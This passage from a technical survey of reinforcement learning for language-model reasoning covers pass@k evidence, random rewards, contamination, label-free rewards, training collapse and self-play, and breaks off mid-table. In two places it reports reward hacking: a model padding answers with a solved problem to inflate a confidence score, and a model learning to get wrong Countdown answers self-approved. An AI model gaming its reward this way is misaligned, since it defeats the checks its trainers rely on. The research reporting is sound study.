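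The 4% mattered, though, so this result supports elicitation less than it seems to. When the researchers kept the same opening and inserted the base model's top choice at the points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points cut accuracy to 4.5%, so reflective words don't help by themselves. Sharpening the base model directly, by sampling in a way that favors responses to which it already assigns high probability, brought no consistent gain on AIME. Training had evidently supplied better choices at a few important points, and sharpening the base model's existing probabilities did not reproduce them.

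With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the combination 67.5%. The combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance, and each of its attempts required running both models. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant and suggests that pass@k can understate what training added. A trained model may make better choices but lose enough variety to cancel out the benefit in pass@k.

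*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RLVR changed which outputs the models produced, but not how they internally represented errors in arithmetic.

### Training with one problem, or with random rewards

If the base model already has the ability, very little information might be enough to bring it out. Yang (2026) recounts in *What Outcome RL Buys* that Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a single example and recovered most of the gain from a full dataset. One problem contains far too little mathematics to explain that gain.

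Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and used rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, the 500 competition problems that Lightman and colleagues used. The first version of their paper gives these gains:

| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy (points) |
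|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the majority of the model's attempts | 27.1 |
| Matching the correct answer, with one training problem | 26.0 |
| Matching an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Using the right format | 13.8 |

A random reward should raise each token's probability about as often as it lowers it. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping in GRPO disturbs this balance and strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. For instance, if ε is 0.2, clipping blocks changes of more than 20% in a token's probability. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which a probability can't reach, so clipping only blocks decreases below 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.01 is limited in both directions, at 0.012 and 0.008. Random rewards therefore tend to favor the more likely token. Qwen2.5-Math already has a strong tendency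 to write code as part of its reasoning, which apparently helps it solve the problems.

Another explanation is contamination, which means that test questions appeared in the model's training text. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B, a comparable model from Meta, could complete 3.8%. If Qwen had memorized many answers, reinforcement learning might only have made it better at recalling them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this view and identifies layers of the network that it says switch the model from reasoning to recall.

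The results fit contamination fairly well. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, and that the Llama and OLMo2 model families improved little or got worse. On a benchmark free of leaked questions, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

However, contamination may not explain everything. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) tested random rewards on training problems presumed to be new to Qwen, though the test problems could still have been contaminated. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), uninformative rewards also helped Llama on two types of task, even though Llama almost never reasons in code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens with coin-toss rewards. The outcome depended heavily on whether the prompt also told the model to solve a math problem. A prompt can apparently bring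 out useful behavior that random updates then happen to reinforce.

Some of the reported gains may also depend on a low starting score for the untrained model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the accuracies in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official results for the same models. They argue that a trained model should at least beat an untrained model that has been given a few examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no further training. Training that only teaches a model to present its answer properly would fail that test.

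These problems most affect the random-reward and single-example figures above, because they all come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Contamination also weakens some of Yue and colleagues' evidence. If the base model produces a memorized answer once in 1,024 attempts, pass@k counts the problem as one it can solve. Contamination is less likely to affect their Llama results and their results on newer coding problems. It does not affect R1-Zero's score on the 2024 Chinese olympiad, which was too recent to have leaked into the training data.

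### Problems the base model never solves

*ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning creates new ability. It reported that much longer training expands the set of problems a model can solve. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), the reported expansion was largest where the starting model was weak.

A controlled experiment in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) gives a clearer example. It sorted difficult problems into five levels and tested the model on problems it had not trained on. At the two hardest levels, the base model failed even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts, roughly what STaR does, improved it faster at first, but the gains soon leveled off.

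*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that training improves the simple steps a model can already do until it can chain them into solutions that were previously out of reach. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in a million attempts, so the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts is 0.1%. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will solve the long problem 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but it would almost never have produced the full solution. Whether that counts as new reasoning depends partly on whether one counts the steps a model can do or the problems it can solve.

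It also depends on having easier problems to practice on, because long problems alone would have produced no successes to reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argues that training needs outside structure of this kind before it can go beyond the base model. When people choose the order of the problems, that order is a form of human input.

*AuXSpec* found a large expansion in what a model could solve on a more practical task, writing precise specifications of what a program should do. The starting model had 27 billion parameters and had already learned from demonstrations. With 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, it solved 85.7%, compared with 96.3% after reinforcement learning. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model couldn't, and failed only one that the starting model solved. The gap narrowed as the number of attempts grew, but the starting model still solved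 fewer problems in 256 attempts than the trained model did in eight.

The gains for models that use tools are less clear. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave models up to 64 attempts at each of 300 problems, some of which involved searching for information. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved 251, compared with 243 for the base model and 247 for a model trained on demonstrations. On pure mathematics, which the reinforcement learning had excluded, the model gained three problems and lost three.

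Other reports of new ability rely on too few attempts to show that the ability is new. *KARL* (2026) describes a search model that did better with two attempts after training than with 16 before it. *PRISM* (2026) tracked coding problems that a model had failed in all 16 attempts and found that the model learned to solve some of them. But a model with a 4% chance of success on each attempt would fail 16 times in a row about half the time. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the base models often needed far more than 16 attempts to catch up with the trained models.

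The most extensive evidence that training does not create new ability comes from Yang's comparison of 20 released models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) with the models they started from. Yang divided each change in accuracy into three parts. "Finishing" means reaching an answer before the token limit, and "reliability" means being right more often after finishing. "Reach" is the released model's success on problems the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the starting model's success on problems the released model got wrong in all eight. Under tight limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. When the starting model had enough tokens, reliability improved. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of problems.

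Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved. After he sampled more attempts or read the solutions, only 3.5% of them, or about five, still appeared to be solvable only by the trained model. For ProRL v2, a successor to the model in the *ProRL* paper, the whole gain on physics at the length limit used in training came from finishing more answers. With eight attempts, it should be easy to mistake luck for new ability, so it is notable that the trained models solved so few problems that the starting models had not. But all 20 starting models could already reason at length, usually because they had learned from a stronger model, so the results may not apply to a model like R1-Zero, which started from text prediction alone. The work is also a preprint by a single independent researcher.

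Reinforcement learning can both draw out reasoning the base model already had and create new reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school math problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterward. Given up to 64 attempts, the model solved all 29 even before training. But when training continued for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even under lenient marking that reduced the effect of formatting. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), a base model's pass@k predicted how well it would do after reinforcement learning, but applying reinforcement learning to early versions of the model raised both pass@1 and pass@32.

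Current evidence suggests that short training runs on familiar mathematics mainly draw out abilities the base model already had. Reinforcement learning can also make new problems solvable in practice, especially when they combine many steps and the model has easier problems to learn from. The direct tests with hundreds of attempts cover only models with up to 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest models. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from a base model with a trillion parameters. It reports that large models have a great deal of untapped potential, but that such training can build only on knowledge from pretraining.

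### How much the base model owes to human writing

Qwen2-Math-7B, the small model released too early to have copied o1's reasoning, did well on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 after DeepSeek trained it. It scored 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 4.6% for the instruction-tuned version. AIME 2025 took place after the model's release, so leaked questions in its pretraining text can't explain the gain. But these scores are for single attempts, so they don't show how many of the problems the base model would have solved with hundreds of attempts.

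DeepSeek-V3-Base is a less clear case because some of the web pages it was trained on contained many answers from OpenAI's models. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the DeepSeek-AI team says the model may have learned from those answers indirectly, although the team did not deliberately add synthetic data. The team also believes that the reasoning in the training text lets the model produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning can then identify and strengthen the good ones. This is close to the elicitation account, but the supplement also says that models can develop advanced reasoning strategies on their own.

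The marks R1-Zero received during reinforcement learning carried far less information than the text its base model was trained on. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, and each mark carried at most one bit, so all the marks together carried less than a megabyte. The base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

A small amount of feedback doesn't limit what a model can discover. AlphaZero became superhuman with only the rules of its games and the results of its own play. But it could begin with random moves, because even a badly played game of chess ends in a result. Random text almost never contains the solution to an olympiad problem, so a language model has to learn from human writing before a verifier can find any successes among its attempts.

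The reasoning people have published falls outside the definition of supervision used here, but in practice it provides much of what paid demonstrations provided for InstructGPT. Accounts of the human effort behind a reasoning model rarely include it, because DeepSeek could collect it from the web instead of commissioning it. Fields with little published reasoning would be a harder test of the method, since a base model would have fewer good attempts to build on.

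## Can a model learn without being told any correct answers?

If short training runs on familiar mathematics mainly bring out what a base model can already do, they might work without reference answers. Label-free training tests that idea. People still choose the problems and write the program that extracts the model's answers, but the program has no reference answers to compare them with. In most versions the reward is intrinsic, meaning it is calculated from the model's own outputs, for example from how many of its attempts agree or how confident it is in what it writes.

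At first, both approaches can work almost as well as training with correct answers. With longer training or more problems, the model usually gets worse, sometimes until it gets almost nothing right.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used a majority vote, as in the original cookie example. For *N* attempts at a problem, the reward is

r(y) = 1 if attempt y ends in the most common of the N answers, and 0 otherwise

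The rest of the training uses GRPO, as R1-Zero's did. In the main experiments, the model made 64 attempts for each vote and trained on 32 of them. The method is called "test-time reinforcement learning" because the model trains on the questions it will be tested on, without their answers.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 after about 80 passes through the exam. On MATH-500, it improved nearly as much as the same model trained on the true answers to the test questions. Llama-3.1-8B gained less on AIME, rising from 4.6% to 10.0%, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero. Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4 points on GPQA Diamond.

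Some of the gain probably has little to do with the vote. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even with random rewards. Before training, a smaller version of it solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22% of the hardest, so it was probably failing for reasons other than mathematics. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072. After training they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on those problems was 71%. The model may largely have learned to write less and state an answer. That explanation fits less well for a Llama model that had already learned to reason from R1's solutions and still improved from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME.

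The vote was also often wrong. When training on AIME 2024 began, it gave the correct answer for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose eight attempts at the cookie problem, whose answer is 6, end in 12, 12, 3, 4, 8, 24, 48 and 96. The vote gives 12, so the two attempts that ended in 12 are wrongly rewarded. The other six are also wrong and correctly get 0, so 75% of the rewards are right.

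This measure makes the method look better than it is. The model solved about 13% of the AIME problems, so a program that gave every attempt 0 would have been right about 87% of the time. The mistakes are also especially harmful because they affect the attempts that GRPO weights most heavily. In the cookie example, it gives each attempt ending in 12 an advantage of +1.73, and each of the others only −0.58.

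### Rewarding confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, dropped the vote and rewarded confidence. Their method, Intuitor, scores a response by its self-certainty:

self-certainty = average over all tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

Here *p* is the model's set of probabilities for the next token, and *U* gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. If the model has no preference, the score is zero. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08. The score measures how lopsided the probabilities are and does not depend on whether the answer is right.

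The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from MATH and compared self-certainty with two other rewards. Two of the tests involve code, which the training did not cover. LiveCodeBench asks for programs, and CRUXEval-O asks what a given program will output. All figures are percentages:

| Reward during training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
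| Matching the true answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Matching the most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, the vote worked as well as true answers, and self-certainty did slightly worse. Self-certainty did best on code, and Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a reward that covers the whole response instead of just its end. Results from a smaller model again suggest that much of the early learning is about form. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2% on GSM8K before training, when it mostly produced repetitive nonsense, and 71.1% afterward.

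Entropy minimization is a similar method that rewards the model for being certain. The entropy of the next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p, is high when the model is undecided and zero when it is certain, so the reward is the negative of the average entropy. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues (2025) with the first study of this method in the post-training of language models. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found gains in several model families, with the largest in models that had scored near zero because they did not follow instructions.

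A model can game a confidence reward. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the base model to measure confidence. After about 100 updates, the model being trained had learned to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its responses grew much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the model being trained measured its own confidence, so the researchers concluded that a scorer that changes along with the model prevents this kind of reward hacking.

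### Why these rewards strengthen existing preferences

He and colleagues explain mathematically why intrinsic rewards help some models and harm others. As in ordinary RLVR, training tries to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, here the model as it stood before the update. Suppose the reward stays fixed and training finds the best possible policy. Moving a little probability from one response to another can then bring no further gain. This means that

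r(y) − β·log(new probability of y / old probability of y)

must be the same for every response. Rearranging gives

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(r(y)/β)

Under a majority vote, *r* is 1 for responses with the most common answer and 0 for the rest. Each full update therefore multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β).

If β = 1, the multiplier is about 2.72. A model might give a certain wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30%, and various others the remaining 30%. The odds of the popular wrong answer are then 40 to 60, or 0.67. One full update raises them to 1.81, a probability of 64%. A second update raises the probability to 83%, and a third to 93%. The right answer falls from 30% to 18%, then 8%, then 3%, because all the less popular answers shrink in proportion. If the right answer had been the one that started at 40%, the same three updates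 would have raised it to 93%.

Real updates move only part of the way. A full update would be drastic, because β is usually far below 1. With Intuitor's β of 0.005, it would multiply the odds by e^200 and make the most common answer practically certain. To see what a full update would do, He and colleagues reused one round of votes for 1,024 small updates. The model's attempts became unanimous, and its accuracy on three sets of competition problems dropped to zero.

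They also trained on four MATH-500 problems separately, using ordinary updates and 1,024 attempts per vote. On each problem, the most common answer started with 7% to 15% of the attempts, kept its lead throughout, and had more than 98% after 50 steps. A smaller vote is less predictable. With eight attempts, the right answer in the 40–30 example would get more votes than the popular wrong one about 29% of the time, so early luck could occasionally lead training to favor the right answer.

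Confidence rewards have a similar effect because a response the model is already likely to produce tends to get a higher reward, which makes it even more likely. But the formal argument is less complete than the paper's abstract suggests. The paper gives a proof for majority voting but only a sketch for rewards based on a response's probability. Self-certainty needs a separate analysis because an improbable response can also score highly on it.

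The arithmetic also treats each problem in isolation, but all problems share one network, so practice on one can change the most common answer to another. Training can therefore do better than the untrained model's majority vote, which would be impossible if problems were independent. In results reported by He and colleagues, a vote among 1,024 attempts by the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time, whereas a single attempt after TTRL was right 68.1% of the time. (They label the test AIME 2024, but the scores after training match those that Zuo and colleagues give for AMC, an easier competition.)

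In a second experiment, the researchers chose six problems for which the response with the highest confidence reward was mostly wrong, and trained the model on one at a time. The model then solved two other problems that it had been getting wrong. The rewards contained almost no correct information about any problem, so the updates must have brought out something useful in some other way, as random rewards sometimes do.

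### Early gains, then collapse

He and colleagues tested whether the gains last by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, with 64 problems per step and eight attempts at each. Early in training, training on majority-vote answers matched or beat training on true answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. The two runs then diverged. In the majority-vote run, the reward kept rising because the attempts agreed more and more, but accuracy on all three competitions fell.

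The researchers tried different sampling temperatures, batch sizes, KL penalties and numbers of attempts for five intrinsic rewards. Splitting each batch into single-problem updates caused collapse within 20 steps, because the later updates relied on votes by an outdated version of the model. Using more attempts per vote also led to earlier collapse, although it should make the vote more reliable. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts and within 220 with 16, but lasted the whole pass through the data with eight. A KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. When the researchers combined the most stable settings and kept training, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

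The rewards failed in different ways:

| Intrinsic reward | What earns a high reward | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Lopsided probabilities for each next token | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy | Repetitive text |
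| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |

The answers are short because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer responses tend to be less probable. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 35%, and a 100-token response about 0.003%. The entropy rewards avoid this by averaging over tokens, but padding an answer with repeated text improves the average because repeated text is easy to predict.

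He and colleagues also tested whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes. They picked 25 MATH-500 problems at random and trained the model on each one separately for 100 rounds, using trajectory-level entropy. They then checked the answer the model gave when it always chose its most probable next token. This answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training just raised the probability of the answer the model had started with.

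*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), by Wang, Lu and colleagues, traces the collapse to wrong votes. In tests on three Qwen3 models, accuracy improved briefly and then fell sharply, and the votes were already becoming less accurate before the fall. When the researchers used the true answers to remove every problem with a wrong vote, training became stable. Training on wrong votes evidently makes the model worse, and it then produces more wrong votes.

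Someone using an intrinsic reward could stop training before the decline begins, but they can't tell when to stop from the reward, because it keeps rising throughout. He and colleagues saw the decline because they tested the model on competition problems with known answers. People who train a model without reference answers may therefore still need some to decide when to stop.

### Small training sets

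Collapse also depends on how many problems the model trains on. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k for 600 steps each. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Repeating the runs for 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds gave the same result. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was also stable, and it improved scores on both AMC and AIME 2024. TTRL trains on small test sets, which could explain why it did so well.

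The researchers suggest that training on a small set changes the model's answers to those problems but not its general behavior. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, and with 512 problems it was about twice that. There may also be a simpler reason. The model learns nothing more from a problem once all eight attempts at it agree, and the run on 32 problems soon reached this point. A larger set keeps producing disagreements, and each wrong vote among them pushes the model in the wrong direction.

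Training can be stable even when the model doesn't learn the right answers. In another run, the researchers chose 32 problems on which a wrong answer won the vote with more than 40% of the attempts. After 100 steps, the vote was still wrong on all 32. Scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved anyway.

### Using collapse to compare base models

Models differ in how long they last before they collapse, and He and colleagues use this to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary RLVR. They record the step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards agree with the true ones. By then, nearly all attempts at nearly every problem end in the same wrong answer. Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later also gained more on AIME 2024 from a full training run with true answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the gap between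 pass@256 and pass@1 did. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the models lasted between 14 and 195 steps, and training all seven in full took 5.6 times as many tokens as testing them this way.

The test could save a developer a lot of computation, but seven models is a small sample. The researchers also say the test needs no reference answers, which seems to conflict with their definition, because checking whether a reward agrees with the true one requires those answers even though the training doesn't. A developer without reference answers would need another sign of collapse.

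### Is collapse inevitable?

He and colleagues describe collapse as a fundamental limit that better engineering can only postpone. Their evidence is strong for the settings they tested, but most of it comes from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and no model had more than 8 billion. When they compared sizes directly, the larger models collapsed sooner, and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters failed well before the one with 1.7 billion. One reason to expect the opposite is that a stronger model casts more correct votes. Zuo and colleagues also found larger gains from larger models, and Zhao and colleagues report that Intuitor still worked with 14 billion parameters.

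Their own results also include runs that did not collapse. A small Qwen model that had learned from R1's solutions kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout its run, while the accuracy of a base model of the same size fell almost to zero by step 200. Training on self-certainty with a KL penalty did not collapse either and was equally stable with any number of attempts, but the model barely improved in those runs. It seems possible to avoid collapse by giving up most of the gain, though that is little help for training longer.

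Several newer methods try to make the vote safer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes accepting an answer as correct only when agreement is strong, and otherwise only marking some answers as probably wrong. The popular wrong answer in the earlier example, with only 40% of the attempts, would presumably not qualify. The same paper describes RESTRAIN, which spreads credit over several answers and penalizes responses with low confidence, and SPINE, which updates only the tokens where the model gives substantial probability to different continuations. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote keeps only the most common answer and may discard the right one.

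These methods may well delay collapse, but they are mostly designed for test-time training, where a plain majority vote can already be stable if the problem set is small. A harder test would use at least 512 problems and run well past 1,000 steps. No filter of this kind can catch an error shared by, say, 95% of the attempts, because the error would pass even a strict threshold. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field has lacked a formal account of when such votes can be trusted.

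*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses shared errors by using a tool to check answers, which can correct the vote. It describes the same cycle as the derivation above, in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes in each round. In the cookie example, a calculator would show that 96 divided by 16 is not 12, however many attempts agreed that it was. The method still needs no reference answer, but the reward no longer depends only on the model's own answers.

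### Letting the model check its own arithmetic

He and colleagues tried an intermediate approach in which the model checks its own answers. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 7 and 10 can make 34 as (10 + 7) × 2. Finding the expression takes some searching, but checking it takes one line of arithmetic. After the model wrote an expression, they asked it in a second prompt whether the expression used each number once and reached the target, and used its answer as the reward.

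The researchers trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. Both did much better with self-checking than with trajectory-level entropy. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model learned to get wrong expressions approved. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles the model actually solved rose throughout. A version of the smaller model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions started above 60% and ended above 80%.

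He and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, with good reason. It comes from small models and one kind of puzzle, whose answers an ordinary program could check perfectly. The accuracy of the rewards settled only somewhere above 50%. The smaller base model learned with only one of the two checking prompts, so whether training worked at all could depend on how people worded the prompt.

The paper classes self-checking as an external reward because whether arithmetic is correct doesn't depend on the model's judgment. But the model still has to do the arithmetic, and it can make mistakes or learn to accept its own wrong answers. The paper's strongest argument for external rewards is that a compiler or proof checker stays reliable as models improve. That argument does not apply when the model does the checking.

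### How few true answers are enough?

A person can also correct the vote by supplying the true answers to some problems. Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. Semi-supervised methods start with a fixed set of answered problems and use it to choose or correct the model's own labels. Active label acquisition selects problems worth sending to a person during training.

The choice matters because true answers differ in how much they change the update. To measure this, Wang and colleagues compare the advantages GRPO would calculate from the true answer, *A*, with those it would calculate from the vote, *Ã*:

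gap = ‖A − Ã‖

The gap between the two sets of advantages is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. Suppose four of eight attempts end in the same wrong answer, two are right, and the other two are wrong in different ways. The vote gives the four matching attempts an advantage of +1 and the rest −1. The true answer gives the two correct attempts +1.73 and the other six −0.58, so the gap is 5.0. If none of the attempts had been right, all the true advantages would be zero and the gap would be 2.8. A true answer is therefore more useful when some attempts are already correct but have been outvoted, because when none are correct it can only cancel a harmful update.

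In a first experiment, the researchers used the true answers to calculate this gap in advance and labeled the problems where it was largest. This worked better than any other method they tried with the same number of labels. Neither labeling random problems nor choosing problems by how the model's answers were distributed prevented collapse.

Nobody can calculate the gap before knowing the answer, so the researchers built a method called CARE to predict it. One small network estimates whether the vote is right from the distribution of answers, the length of the responses, and the model's internal activity. CARE keeps the problems with the most trustworthy votes, giving less weight to those it is less sure about. For the others, a second network predicts the gap. Problems with a large predicted gap go to a person, and CARE drops the rest. With true answers for 20% of the problems, it beat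 TTRL on mathematics and logic in several model families and sizes, and closed much of the distance to training with every answer.

For a dataset as large as DAPO-17k, 20% would still be about 3,400 answers. These would probably cost more than average, since CARE selects problems on which the model's vote looks unreliable, and those are likely to be difficult for people too. People also have to supply the answers during training, because CARE selects problems based on the model's latest attempts. CARE's stated aim is to maximize the accuracy of the best version of the model saved during training, and identifying that version requires testing the saved versions on problems with known answers.

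The minimum number of correct answers needed probably depends on the purpose of the training. In the earlier experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on a single problem and its correct answer produced most of the gain, so a short run that draws out existing ability may need hardly any. A longer run needs correct answers for as long as the model keeps making the same mistakes in most of its attempts at a problem.

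## Can a model set its own training problems?

Label-free training doesn't need reference answers, but people still write the problems. In self-play, a proposer sets the problems instead, and a solver attempts them. The same model can play both roles. But a newly invented problem comes without an answer, and nobody has judged whether it is worth practicing.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) get the answers by running code. Their model writes a small program, a Python interpreter runs it, and the model then must reason about what the program does. The title refers to training "with zero data", meaning no one supplies problems or answers for the reinforcement learning.

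### Three tasks from one program

Suppose the model writes a function that returns x² + 1 and chooses 3 as its input. The interpreter runs the function and returns 10. By hiding different parts of this record, the system can make three kinds of task:

- In deduction, the solver sees the function and the input 3, and has to predict the output, 10.
- In abduction, it sees the function and the output 10, and has to find an input that produces it. Both 3 and −3 count, because the interpreter runs the function on whatever the solver suggests and compares the outputs.
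- In induction, it sees some inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write the function. If it sees only that 0 gives 1 and 1 gives 2, it might write x + 1. The interpreter also tests it on pairs it has not seen, and x + 1 fails when the input is 3.

The proposer writes a program and the interpreter runs it to get the answer, so the proposer doesn't have to solve its own problem. Before accepting a program, the system checks that it runs without errors and produces an output, uses no packages from a list of potentially harmful ones, and gives the same output when run twice.

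For deduction and abduction, the proposer is shown a few earlier tasks and told to write something different. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description. The researchers started the process with a single program that returns its input unchanged, and say the base model could have started without it.

### How hard should the problems be?

The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If *s* is the fraction of the solver's attempts that are correct, then

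proposer's reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

The proposer therefore gets no reward for a task that the solver always or never gets right. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 if the solver succeeds once, 0.5 if it succeeds four times, and 0.125 if it succeeds seven times. Zhao and colleagues say this favors tasks of moderate difficulty, although the reward is highest when the solver succeeds only once.

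Both descriptions make sense once we account for chance. If the solver's true probability of success on each attempt is *p*, the average reward over many sets of eight attempts is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. A task with a 1% chance of success earns only 0.07 on average, because all eight attempts usually fail. The average reward peaks at 0.65, when *p* is about 26%. With 64 attempts, it would peak when *p* is about 6%, so more attempts would push the proposer towards harder problems.

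A reward of zero makes the proposer less likely to write similar tasks, but it doesn't remove the task. The system stores every valid deduction or abduction task regardless of its reward, and may reuse it to fill a training batch.

Training the proposer added little to the gain from self-play. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, self-play raised the average score on code and math from 39.8% to 46.8%. When the researchers trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its prompt, the score was 45.4%. Removing the earlier examples from the deduction and abduction prompts lowered the score more, to 43.8%, and using only deduction tasks lowered it to 43.3%.

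### Did it beat human-selected problems?

The gains grew with model size. The table shows average scores in percent before and after self-play for three Qwen coding models and Llama-3.1-8B. The overall gain is the average of the code and math gains.

| Starting model | Code | Mathematics | Overall gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
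| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |

Mathematics is the only area where the gains rise steadily with model size, although the training used only code. Reasoning about programs could carry over to mathematics, as Zhao and colleagues argue, or self-play could have brought out mathematical ability the Qwen models already had. Self-play raised the mathematics score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 27.5% to 38.4%. The version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions scored 37.0% without self-play.

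According to the abstract, the method outperforms models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples. The best self-play model with 7 billion parameters had the highest overall score, 50.4%, against 48.6% for Open-Reasoner-Zero, which trained on 57,000 problems. But the self-play model started from the code-specialized Qwen model, while Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general one. When self-play also started from the general model, it reached 46.8%, below Open-Reasoner-Zero. The best competing model that started from the code-specialized model scored 44.3%, well below self-play's 50.4%. The best self-play model led by only 0.3 points on coding, and several models trained on human-selected math problems did better at mathematics. On Llama, a comparison method with human-selected problems also gained more than self-play, 4.5 points against 3.2.

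Matching such models without any supplied problems is still impressive, but people did supply the interpreter, the three task types, the prompts, the safety checks and the rewards. The base model had also learned from human-written code and mathematics.

### Taking answers from a vote

An interpreter can answer only questions that can be written as programs. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote instead, so its problems can be in ordinary language. It makes two copies of a base model, a Challenger that sets problems and a Solver that answers them. According to *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), GRPO trains each copy in turn while the other stays frozen.

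According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), the Challenger's main reward is

1 − 2 × |v − 1/2|

where *v* is the fraction of the Solver's answers that agree with the most common one. The reward is highest when half of them agree. A penalty for repetition groups similar questions together and charges each one for the size of its group. If a quarter of a batch consists of near-copies of one question, each of them loses 0.25.

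The two systems reward difficulty differently, as an example with eight attempts shows:

| Attempts that are correct (Absolute Zero) or agree (R-Zero) | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
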